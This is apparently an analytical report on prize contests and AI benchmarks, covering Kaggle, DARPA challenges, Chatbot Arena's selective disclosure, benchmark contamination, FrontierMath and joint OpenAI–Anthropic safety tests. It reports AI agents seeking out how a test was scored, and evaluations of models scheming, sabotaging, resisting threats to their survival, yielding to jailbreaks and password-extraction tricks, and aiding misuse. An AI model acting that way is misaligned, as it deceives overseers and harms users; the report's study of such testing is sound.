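The effect on submissions is suspiciously large compared with the model's 21%, possibly because the two comparisons differed. In the simulations without a ranking, teams still saw their own scores, but Lemus and Marshall write that the student contests without a ranking gave players no feedback. If the students couldn't see even their own scores, they had little reason to submit again, and the experiment measured the effect of getting any feedback as well as the effect of seeing how rivals were doing.

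Newer work is less favourable to rankings. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, analyse contests in which people pay for each attempt and the best one wins. They show that when the end date is fixed, a public ranking can lead to fewer attempts and a worse winning result on average. This is consistent with the Kaggle results, which also varied from contest to contest, and it means a sponsor shouldn't assume a ranking will help.

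Every extra attempt benefits a company that needs a good prediction program, but a sponsor testing AI models may not want more attempts, because they also let a developer pick a lucky score. Kaggle reduces this problem by using separate data to pick the winner. A sealed test that allows one entry per developer avoids it, but a live ranking then has nothing to show until the next round.

### Paying some of the prize early

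A sponsor can also divide a prize over time. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2025) compares a single prize at the end with schemes that pay part of the money earlier. An early attempt is worth little if rivals have months left to beat it. Paying whoever leads at the halfway point makes an early attempt more valuable, but leaves less money for later.

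Suppose a contest has two periods and a $1,000 prize, and each attempt costs $150. An early attempt has a 40% chance of leading at halfway, and any attempt has a 10% chance of being good enough to win at the end. If the sponsor pays everything at the end, an attempt is worth $100 and nobody makes one. If the sponsor pays $300 at halfway and $700 at the end, an early attempt is worth $190 (40% of $300 plus 10% of $700), so people try. The split can also reduce effort. If an attempt costs only $80, a single final prize is enough to make people try in both periods. With the split, a late attempt is worth $70, so people stop after the first period.

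The model fitted to the 57 Kaggle contests suggests that the first case is more common. The best of the simple schemes could match the results of a single final prize with 52% of the money. Of the six kinds of scheme Lemus and Marshall simulated, the most effective paid one prize to the first person to reach a fixed score and another to the leader at the end.

They then tested three schemes on students in groups of up to five at two universities:

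- The leader at the end got everything.
- The leader two days before the end got 30%, and the final leader got 70%.
- The first to pass a fixed score got 30%, and the final leader got 70%.

The third scheme improved results by more than the model had predicted. But Lemus and Marshall also cite a laboratory experiment on a two-stage contest, by Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in which a single prize at the end raised effort by 41%. The best timing seems to depend on the contest, particularly on how much the prospect of future rivals discourages people.

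A prize for reaching a fixed score fits AI testing better than a prize for leading at halfway, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's result. It also resembles DARPA's requirement that a vehicle finish the course. Under a scheme like the third one, a team that got through the 2005 qualifying event might have earned a reward, as DARPA first planned for some teams in 2007.

### Cash, recognition and the historical record

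Only about a third of the TopCoder algorithm contests had cash prizes, and TopCoder's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without them. The statistics fit this reasonably well. In contests without cash prizes, one more rival lowered the average score by 5.7 points, close to the 4.6 for all contests, so people seemed to care about winning even when they couldn't win money.

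TopCoder's competitors had other reasons to care. TopCoder publishes everyone's ratings, and companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get one, so a high rating could easily be worth more than a few hundred dollars to a young programmer. TopCoder did not assign cash at random, though, so the executives' impression is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. It agrees with Kay and Schroeder's finding that reputation was an important reason for DARPA's teams to enter.

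Researchers need historical records to tell whether prizes change an industry over decades, because a single contest can't show this. Graff Zivin and Lyons cite a study of a century of agricultural prizes, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), as evidence that financial prizes can be an important incentive. A record of many prizes is much better evidence than one famous success because it also includes forgotten prizes.

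Famous successes can also be misleading. Khan's *Inventing Prizes* argues that the standard accounts of several prizes, including the British longitude prize, are historically inaccurate. Another example is the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photographic process, which people often describe as a patent buyout, although Daguerre never had a French patent and had lobbied the government for support. Khan also points out that innovation prizes declined markedly during the nineteenth century, which is some evidence against the view that they obviously work. The 2005 race is far better documented than these older cases, but people likewise remember it because somebody won.

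### Where the findings agree with the theory

Theory and data agree most clearly on the effect of the number of rivals. In the simple model, in which a team's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, each of 20 equal entrants should spend 24% less than each of 15. The average TopCoder score fell by 8%. Both figures fall, as expected, but they aren't directly comparable, because a person who tries 24% less hard for 75 minutes may lose less than 24% of the points. Explaining why the most skilled people performed better requires the newer theory.

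The evidence on prize structure is less consistent. In Moldovanu and Sela's example with three contestants, the best split of the money produced only about 4% more effort than a single prize. Some of Graff Zivin and Lyons's comparisons could detect only differences of more than 22%, so they could not have detected an effect that small. Their result on novelty fits better with the idea that winner-take-all prizes encourage risk-taking. However, they found no sign that people who liked risk did better under the single prize, which one might expect if risk-taking were the explanation.

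The theory allows rankings to have both good and bad effects, so almost any result would be consistent with it. The Kaggle results also don't test the model by Halac and colleagues in which hiding results keeps people working, because that model is about goals that may be impossible. In a prediction contest, everyone knows that some answer is possible, and a rival's low score is no reason to think the task is hopeless.

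The experiment on sharing gives a reason to doubt one hopeful argument about AI. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish everything they learn lose their reason to race, so they slow down. Boudreau and Lakhani's participants also put in less effort when they had to share, but they reached a much higher score because each person could build on the others' work. If the same happened among AI labs, full sharing could reduce each lab's effort and still speed up progress in capability. The experiment doesn't refute the argument, because Gan's labs also slow down out of concern about a shared danger, and the participants faced no danger.

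### From programmers to companies

The largest prize in the online contests studied was $500,000, for a Kaggle contest that ran for two years, and many TopCoder contests paid nothing. A frontier developer may earn billions from a model. Some of the findings should still apply to such companies, but others should apply much less well.

The most transferable findings are largely statistical. The best of many attempts will usually beat the best of a few, whether students or companies make them. Copying makes programmers' entries more alike, and it would probably do the same among AI labs.

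Findings about effort are less certain. A company decides how hard to work mainly based on its market, and the rules of one test will rarely change that, but they could affect how much it prepares for the test. The student experiment suggests that people may prepare a lot more when they can see how they rank, even with only $50 to win. Companies have a much stronger interest in their public ranking than the students did.

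The findings about willingness to take part are the least transferable to AI developers. In every experiment here, people volunteered before they learned which rules they would face. A developer would read the rules first and could stay out if it expected to do badly. It could also lose customers over a poor result, a risk none of the volunteers faced.

Disclosure probably matters more to companies than to contest participants. When Boudreau and Lakhani's participants had to share their code immediately, 26% fewer of them took part than in the group that shared at the end. Most of them had little reason to protect a program that was useful for only one contest. A company whose methods stay valuable for a year or more has much more to lose, and might object even to sharing at the end. The drop in the experiment therefore probably underestimates how strongly AI developers would react to a rule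 that made them publish their methods.

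## What happened when AI developers competed on common benchmarks

AI researchers were competing on shared tests decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, mostly without large prizes. DARPA helped establish the practice in the 1980s, well before its desert races.

### Speech recognition and ImageNet

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, dismissed much of the research on speech recognition as untrustworthy. When DARPA started a new speech programme in the mid-1980s, it set up scoring that outsiders could trust. All the laboratories got the same recordings for training their programs. For each evaluation, a government standards agency (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) sent out new recordings, collected the programs' transcripts and scored them by the same rules. The laboratories then met to explain their methods. Researchers call this the common task method.

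The main score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "list all ships" and the program writes "list the ships now", it has made two errors in three words, a rate of 67%. An early task used questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. As error rates fell, DARPA moved on to newspaper articles read aloud and then to telephone conversations.

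DARPA paid American laboratories through contracts and offered no big prize for first place. A laboratory with poor scores might lose its next contract, but a close second place was still very valuable. Some foreign laboratories, including one at Cambridge University, took part without DARPA's money, so they must have found some value in the comparison itself.

The ImageNet contest, which university researchers ran every year from 2010 to 2017, tested programs that recognise objects in photographs. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses about each new picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Most other teams soon switched to neural networks, and by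 2017 the best error rate was about 2%.

The Toronto team won no large cash prize, but Google soon bought the company its three members had set up, reportedly for $44 million. Contests can attract strong entries without winner-take-all prize money, as long as entrants get something else they value. It is harder to say how much the contests sped up progress because, as with the 2005 race, nobody ran the same research without them. ImageNet's organisers also gave the field a huge set of labelled pictures, which might have been just as useful without a ranking, and graphics processors had recently made large networks much cheaper to train.

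ImageNet also had an early case of a company testing too often. In 2015 the organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit answers at least 200 times in about six months. The rules allowed two submissions a week, or about 50 in that time. Each submission gave the team another score on the hidden answers, so it could keep whichever changes happened to raise the score.

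### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena's organisers allowed developers to disclose results selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate one for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

If 27 versions are equally good and luck affects them independently, the best score is on average about 2σ too high, where σ is the standard deviation of the luck. The chance of an even bigger error is considerable:

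1. A single version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than 2σ above its true level.
2. The chance that all 27 do is 0.977 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 54%.
3. So there is a 46% chance that at least one version scores more than 2σ too high.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model in the Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, which makes σ roughly 10. The best of 27 such scores would be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can matter a lot for a ranking. In this experiment, four other models ranked in the 17-point gap between the two copies.

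LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that even 50 private tests would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points, and the standard error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena also objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, but the difference between the copies' scores was luck, and a company exploits that kind of luck when it publishes only its best score.

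LMArena was right about a larger claim, though. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had to assume, so the figures are poor evidence of what happened on the real leaderboard.

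LMArena's best argument is that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for users too. The strength of this argument depends on how much the versions differ in quality. Suppose true quality and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would be real. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, but one comparison can't show how much of the 38-point difference was luck.

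After the criticism, LMArena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes are a good way to correct for luck, because nobody used them to choose the winner. The threshold of 10 versions seems too high, since the best of 10 equally good versions still scores about 1.5σ too high, three-quarters of the advantage from testing 27. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit companies to about three versions at a time and publish every score, but LMArena's policy is to publish results only for models that the public can use.

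The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that every developer may test privately, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Neither side is neutral, since many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has a reputation to protect.

### Training on the leaderboard's own data

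A company whose models appear often on Chatbot Arena also sees more of what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received a combined 30%. When Cohere went from one private version to three, its share of the tracked prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To test how useful such data are, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. The paper notes that rankings on ArenaHard and Arena are almost perfectly correlated, but that correlation is for models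 in general and might not hold for a model trained specifically for this kind of question. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can improve at one test without improving much elsewhere.

### How much contamination raises scores

The clearest early measurement of contamination used school arithmetic. GSM8k, a test OpenAI made public in 2021, includes problems such as how many pages someone writes in a year if they write a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind and compared models' scores on the two sets.

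The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% they would get by guessing.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on it. With sets of this size, the score of a model that gets 80% right could easily differ by two or three points between the two sets through luck, so the small gaps mean little. An 8-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word also tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

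The scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Their developers may have filtered the test out of the training data, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Among the models from the French company Mistral, only the largest showed no sign of memorising, and it would be odd for Mistral to have filtered the data for that model alone.

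A newer study by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), however, found that contamination inflates scores more as models get bigger. This is compatible with the arithmetic results. A bigger model may memorise more, but it gains nothing from memorising a problem it can already solve, so contamination is most dangerous on tests that are still hard.

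A cybersecurity test from September 2026 shows how big the difference between old and new tasks can be. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company worried its models had seen the older flaws in training, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
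| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI did not match the two sets for difficulty the way Zhang and colleagues did, and the newer flaws could be harder to exploit. Astra was well ahead on both sets, so the old test ranked the two models correctly, even if it greatly overstated how well both could attack current software.

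In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues found a similar pattern when they collected new test pictures for ImageNet by the original method. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. A public test can therefore be fairly good at comparing systems but misleading about their absolute performance, which often matters more for safety.

Keeping the questions secret gives only limited protection, because an evaluator testing a company's model normally sends the questions to the company's computers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with their new problems, and they kept a few back in case the rest leaked.

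### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private, but for a time most of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know who else could read them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing.

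Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement in FrontierMath. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3, a new model with a record score on it. Epoch later acknowledged that many contributors had not known about the arrangement and that it should have told them more. In a reply quoted in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI staff said the company had not done so.

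Even if OpenAI kept its word, access could have helped it. A developer that knows which areas of mathematics a test covers can collect more training data on those areas, and one that has the answers can score as many versions of its model as it likes. OpenAI's rivals could do neither. The money also paid for a test that Epoch might not have afforded otherwise, and Epoch remained free to test anyone's models on it.

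The held-out solutions later made it possible to check for an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the OpenAI model's scores on problems with and without held-out solutions. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a smaller, harder set.

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
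| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, which is somewhat reassuring. But on Tiers 1–3, only a gap of about 15 points or more would have been significant, so the check could have missed a modest advantage.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, about 19 months after the benchmark's launch, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections for errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12. Outsiders could not have done much of this checking, because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Mistakes in a test can also hide differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite two models that made the same number of errors on GSM8k. After other researchers cleaned up the test, one made eight times as many errors as the other. In October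 2026, Epoch started publishing reviews of other people's benchmarks (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

By late 2026, the leading models had come close to the maximum score on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

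Some of the rise in scores probably came from the corrections, since no model can get a perfect score on a test with errors in its answer key. OpenAI's access to some of the solutions can't explain much of the rise. Anthropic had no such access, and Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. But the best model now gets 40 out of 41, so the test can no longer separate the leading models.

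One replacement, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. In the initial test, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

The fixed list also addresses a common form of selective disclosure in mathematics, where developers announce the problems their models solve and rarely mention the failures. Contamination is still possible, because the literature may already contain a solution that the experts don't know about. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author had never heard of.

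### Different rules for the same test

Scores on a common test can also differ because developers run it differently. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns to handle unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when connected to the test through OpenAI's own software. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which is the same for every company (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

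OpenAI says it changed two settings to better match real use, not to target this test. If so, 99.9% may be the more useful figure for a customer who will run Astra the same way. But it is a poor figure for comparing Astra with a rival, unless the rival's developer also gets to choose its settings. The connecting software made a difference of 37 points, which is larger than most gaps between leading models.

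### Why weaker contestants work on the score

*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contests in which people can raise their scores by doing better work, by preparing for the scoring, or both. Creative effort, such as designing a new method, helps able contestants more than others. Mechanistic effort, which means following known procedures such as trying hundreds of settings, helps everyone equally. AI tools make mechanistic effort more productive, and the organiser sees only the final score.

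In a simple version of the model, creative effort *a* adds *θ*√*a* points to a score and mechanistic effort *b* adds *γ*√*b*, where *θ* is the contestant's ability and *γ* is the strength of the AI tools. The minimum total effort needed to reach a score of *s* is then *s*²/(*θ*² + *γ*²). The table shows this effort for a score of 10.

| | Able contestant (*θ* = 2) | Weak contestant (*θ* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
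| Weak AI tools (*γ* = 1) | 20 | 50 |
| Strong AI tools (*γ* = 10) | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A high score is good evidence of ability when tools are weak, because a weak contestant has to work two and a half times as hard as a strong one. Strong tools cut that difference to 3%, so the score is almost no evidence of ability. In the full model, when AI tools are good enough, contestants put in no creative effort and their scores look alike.

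Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with someone who works alone, and find that competition leads weaker contestants, but not stronger ones, to put too much into mechanistic effort. They also had a language model count the techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle contests held before ChatGPT. Stronger contestants used about as many mechanistic techniques as weaker ones but more creative ones (about 50% more by one of the paper's figures, and twice as many by another).

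The model fits the AI industry fairly well. Trying 27 versions of an AI model on a leaderboard looks a lot like mechanistic effort, and developers get better AI tools for it every few months. AI models may also add to the problem. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had sought out information about how a test was scored.

Qiu and colleagues prove that concentrating rewards more heavily on the top places brings out more creative effort, which is an argument for something like DARPA's single prize. Such a prize may not help much with AI benchmarks, because the market already rewards the leading developers steeply, and that didn't stop Meta from testing 27 versions. Steep rewards also encourage developers to gamble when scores are noisy. Qiu and colleagues also recommend setting tasks that known procedures can't solve, which seems safer for a test of AI models.

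### Whether leaderboards make models alike

Developers who all aim at the same leaderboard might end up building much the same model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat this competition as a game. Each developer divides its spending among capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible for the money. Spending on each capability has diminishing returns.

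In one of their examples, two developers compete on two equally important capabilities, and each is four times as productive at a different one. Each specialises completely, spending one unit on its strength and nothing on its weakness. It then wins two-thirds of the comparisons on its strength and one-third on its weakness. Spending a little more on its strength would bring a benefit about equal to the extra amount spent, while spending a little on its weakness would bring only half the amount spent.

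If both developers have the higher productivity at both capabilities, then by the same formulas each spends 1.25 units on each capability, and they build identical models. Each still wins half of all comparisons but spends two and a half times as much as before.

Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, two developers with very different methods end up with almost the same balance of capabilities, because the spending that helps each of them most happens to improve the capability with more weight in the ranking. An organiser can therefore influence what developers build by changing the weights.

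Raman and colleagues then analyzed data on 422 models from Chatbot Arena (now called LM Arena) between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared developers across eight categories after removing differences in overall strength. On average, developers were no more alike than if their strengths had been shuffled at random, though some did cluster. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were both relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics.

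Some of these strengths and weaknesses lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. But the differences between categories have shrunk recently, and developers tend to fix their weaknesses. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model improved by about 5 points more in that category.

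Overall performance has become much more even across models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Selective disclosure distorts rankings more when scores are this close, because a lucky 20-point gain can move a model past more rivals.

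Customers have also spread their use more widely among developers. The researchers used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. They measured the effective number of developers, which is 2 if two developers share the traffic equally but only about 1.2 if one has 90% of it. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of all AI use, and software chooses the model for some of its traffic, so other customers may behave differently.

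These results are mildly encouraging about leaderboards, but they don't show that leaderboards caused any of this. Even without a ranking, developers would probably have copied one another's successful methods, and customers' needs would have given them reasons to specialise. The data do show that the models were not interchangeable after more than two years of competition on a popular leaderboard.

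### What leaderboards do well

Leaderboards are a cheap way to compare AI models. DARPA spent about $7.8 million to compare 23 vehicles once, while Chatbot Arena has compared hundreds of models using votes that people cast for free. Public benchmarks cost even less to reuse, and anyone can rerun them and check for mistakes. Cruz and Aji want a sealed exam but would keep ordinary benchmarks alongside it for similar reasons.

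Common benchmarks also help newcomers. A team of three from Toronto could beat every established group at ImageNet because the organisers scored everyone in the same way. The Arena data cover 59 organisations, most of which could never have paid for a large independent comparison with OpenAI and Google. Arena may not have treated small developers fully equally, but many customers would never have heard of them without its leaderboard.

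Fast feedback is also useful because a developer can learn within days whether users like a change. Live rankings increased effort in most of the Kaggle contests. An organiser can keep this benefit without rewarding lucky scores by counting only votes cast after the model's release in the published score.

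## Tests that rival AI companies have taken or run together

Rival AI companies have already done some of what a shared evaluation would require. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and several developers have tested their models on the same mathematics exam. Computer makers regularly run a speed test called MLPerf under rules they helped write. DARPA has also run a contest for AI systems that repair software. The table compares these cases with the work of outside testers.

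| Case | Who set the test | Who ran it | Entries fixed beforehand? | What became public | What participants gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Each company | Each company, on the other's models | Yes, the models were already on sale | Two reports | A rival's view of their models' faults |
| Mathematics olympiad | The olympiad | Each company, on its own model | Outsiders couldn't check | The problems, and the scores companies chose to announce | Prestige |
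| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | DARPA | Yes | Scores and the finalists' code | Prize money |
| MLPerf | A group of companies and researchers | Each company, on its own machines | No | Speeds and code | Marketing |
| Outside testers | The tester | The tester | Usually | Often only what the developer allows | Credibility |

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published their results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Customers could already use all six models, so neither company could enter a specially prepared version or choose the best of many versions.

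OpenAI ran its tests through the interface that Anthropic's customers use. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests. This access reveals little about how a rival builds its models, which probably made it easier to agree to.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- Whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password, and the user tried to extract it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when the user's requests conflicted with the hidden instructions.
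- Whether tricks known as jailbreaks can get a model to ignore its safety training. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario they drew level with o3 after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
- Whether a model makes up facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements.
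- Whether a model schemes against the people it works for. Here o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

Anthropic published its half of the findings on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Its researchers used simulated scenarios to test how the models handled misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and threats to their own survival. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

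The results for o4-mini are a good argument for having more than one company set the tests. It resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks better than the Claude models did, but it was among the models that most often cooperated with misuse in Anthropic's scenarios. Someone who read only OpenAI's results would have thought too highly of the model.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

OpenAI warned that the exercise was not an exact comparison. Each company knew its own models much better than its rival's and used its existing tests with few changes. OpenAI also left out one group of tests because the two companies structure their models' instructions differently.

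Some tests may have been biased against OpenAI's models. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that made particular models fail, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the others. Suppose two models each give in to 10% of possible attacks, independently of each other. If the testers keep only the attacks that worked on the first model, it will fail every time and the second only 10% of the time, although they are equally robust. OpenAI said Claude's good results on this test were to be expected for that reason. A common test should therefore draw its attacks from people who worked on every entrant's models, or on none.

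The two companies also had not agreed on how to score a refusal. Suppose a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bolder one declines 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If only right answers count, the bolder model wins by 45 to 15. If a model also loses two points for each wrong answer, the cautious one wins by −15 to −45. Either rule is defensible, so the organiser of a shared evaluation has to choose one before anyone sees the results.

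The companies seem to have gained mostly information. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations it had not focused on, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing, and that an outside result confirmed its internal findings about its reasoning models. OpenAI also got some publicity. It had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, and its report repeatedly mentions that model's improvements.

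The exercise did not depend on good relations. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new models. Anthropic told Wired at the time that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing. But a rival can end such a test by closing an account, so an independent organiser with a contract would be safer.

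OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and said more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier. It is unclear whether the two companies held another round in 2026. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Outsiders can use such tools to run similar tests on any public model without asking two rivals to cooperate.

### The mathematics olympiad as a sealed exam

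The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. They get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each written proof is worth up to seven points. Nobody outside the olympiad sees the problems before the exam, and the organisers publish them afterwards, so the test is fully sealed for students.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42, exactly the minimum for a gold medal. Each had solved five of the six problems. The difference was in who marked the proofs:

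- Google DeepMind had arranged for the olympiad's own graders to mark its model's proofs by the standards they used for students.
- OpenAI hired three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. It published the proofs, so that anyone could check them.

Both companies scored exactly at the gold cutoff, so either would have missed gold if it had lost a single point. Official graders are used to deciding how many points to deduct for a small gap in a proof, and they had no stake in the result. OpenAI's graders may have been just as strict, but the company chose them. OpenAI also announced its result two days before Google did, and the two sides disagreed over how long the organisers had asked companies to wait. If OpenAI had entered officially, the choice of graders and the timing would have been simple to settle in advance.

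The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could confirm that proofs were correct, but not how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that companies could also withdraw without reporting that they had failed. If ten companies each have a 20% chance of reaching gold, and those that fail say nothing, the public will see two golds on average and no failures. The olympiad avoids this problem with students by publishing all their scores.

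Publishing the problems did let outsiders run a fairer comparison. Researchers at MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, well short of the 19 needed for bronze. The results the companies announced therefore came from unreleased systems far ahead of what customers had.

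In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores, according to NDTV. The exam can't show which of two systems with full marks is better. An organiser who wanted to keep comparing leading models would need much harder problems every year, and the olympiad's organisers have no reason to set them because the exam is meant for teenagers.

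### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has returned to prize contests for AI with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA planted the flaws, so it knew how many there were.

The prizes came to $29.5 million, and DARPA spread them widely:

| Stage | Prizes |
| --- | --- |
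| Start | $1 million to each of seven small companies |
| Semi-final, August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven teams |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the first three places |

Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech, won the final with about 393 points to 219 for the security firm Trail of Bits, a far clearer win than Stanley's in 2005. Team Atlanta earned $6 million from the last two stages, and Trail of Bits earned the same total because it had also received one of the early grants for small companies. As in 2007, DARPA chose not to give all the money to one winner, and Team Atlanta received about a fifth of it.

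In the final, the teams together found 54 planted flaws, or 86% of the total, up from 37% in the semi-final. They repaired 43 of the 54 and also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. According to DARPA, an average task cost about $152. The contest doesn't account for all of the improvement, since the AI models that the teams relied on also got better during that year and the two rounds used different tasks.

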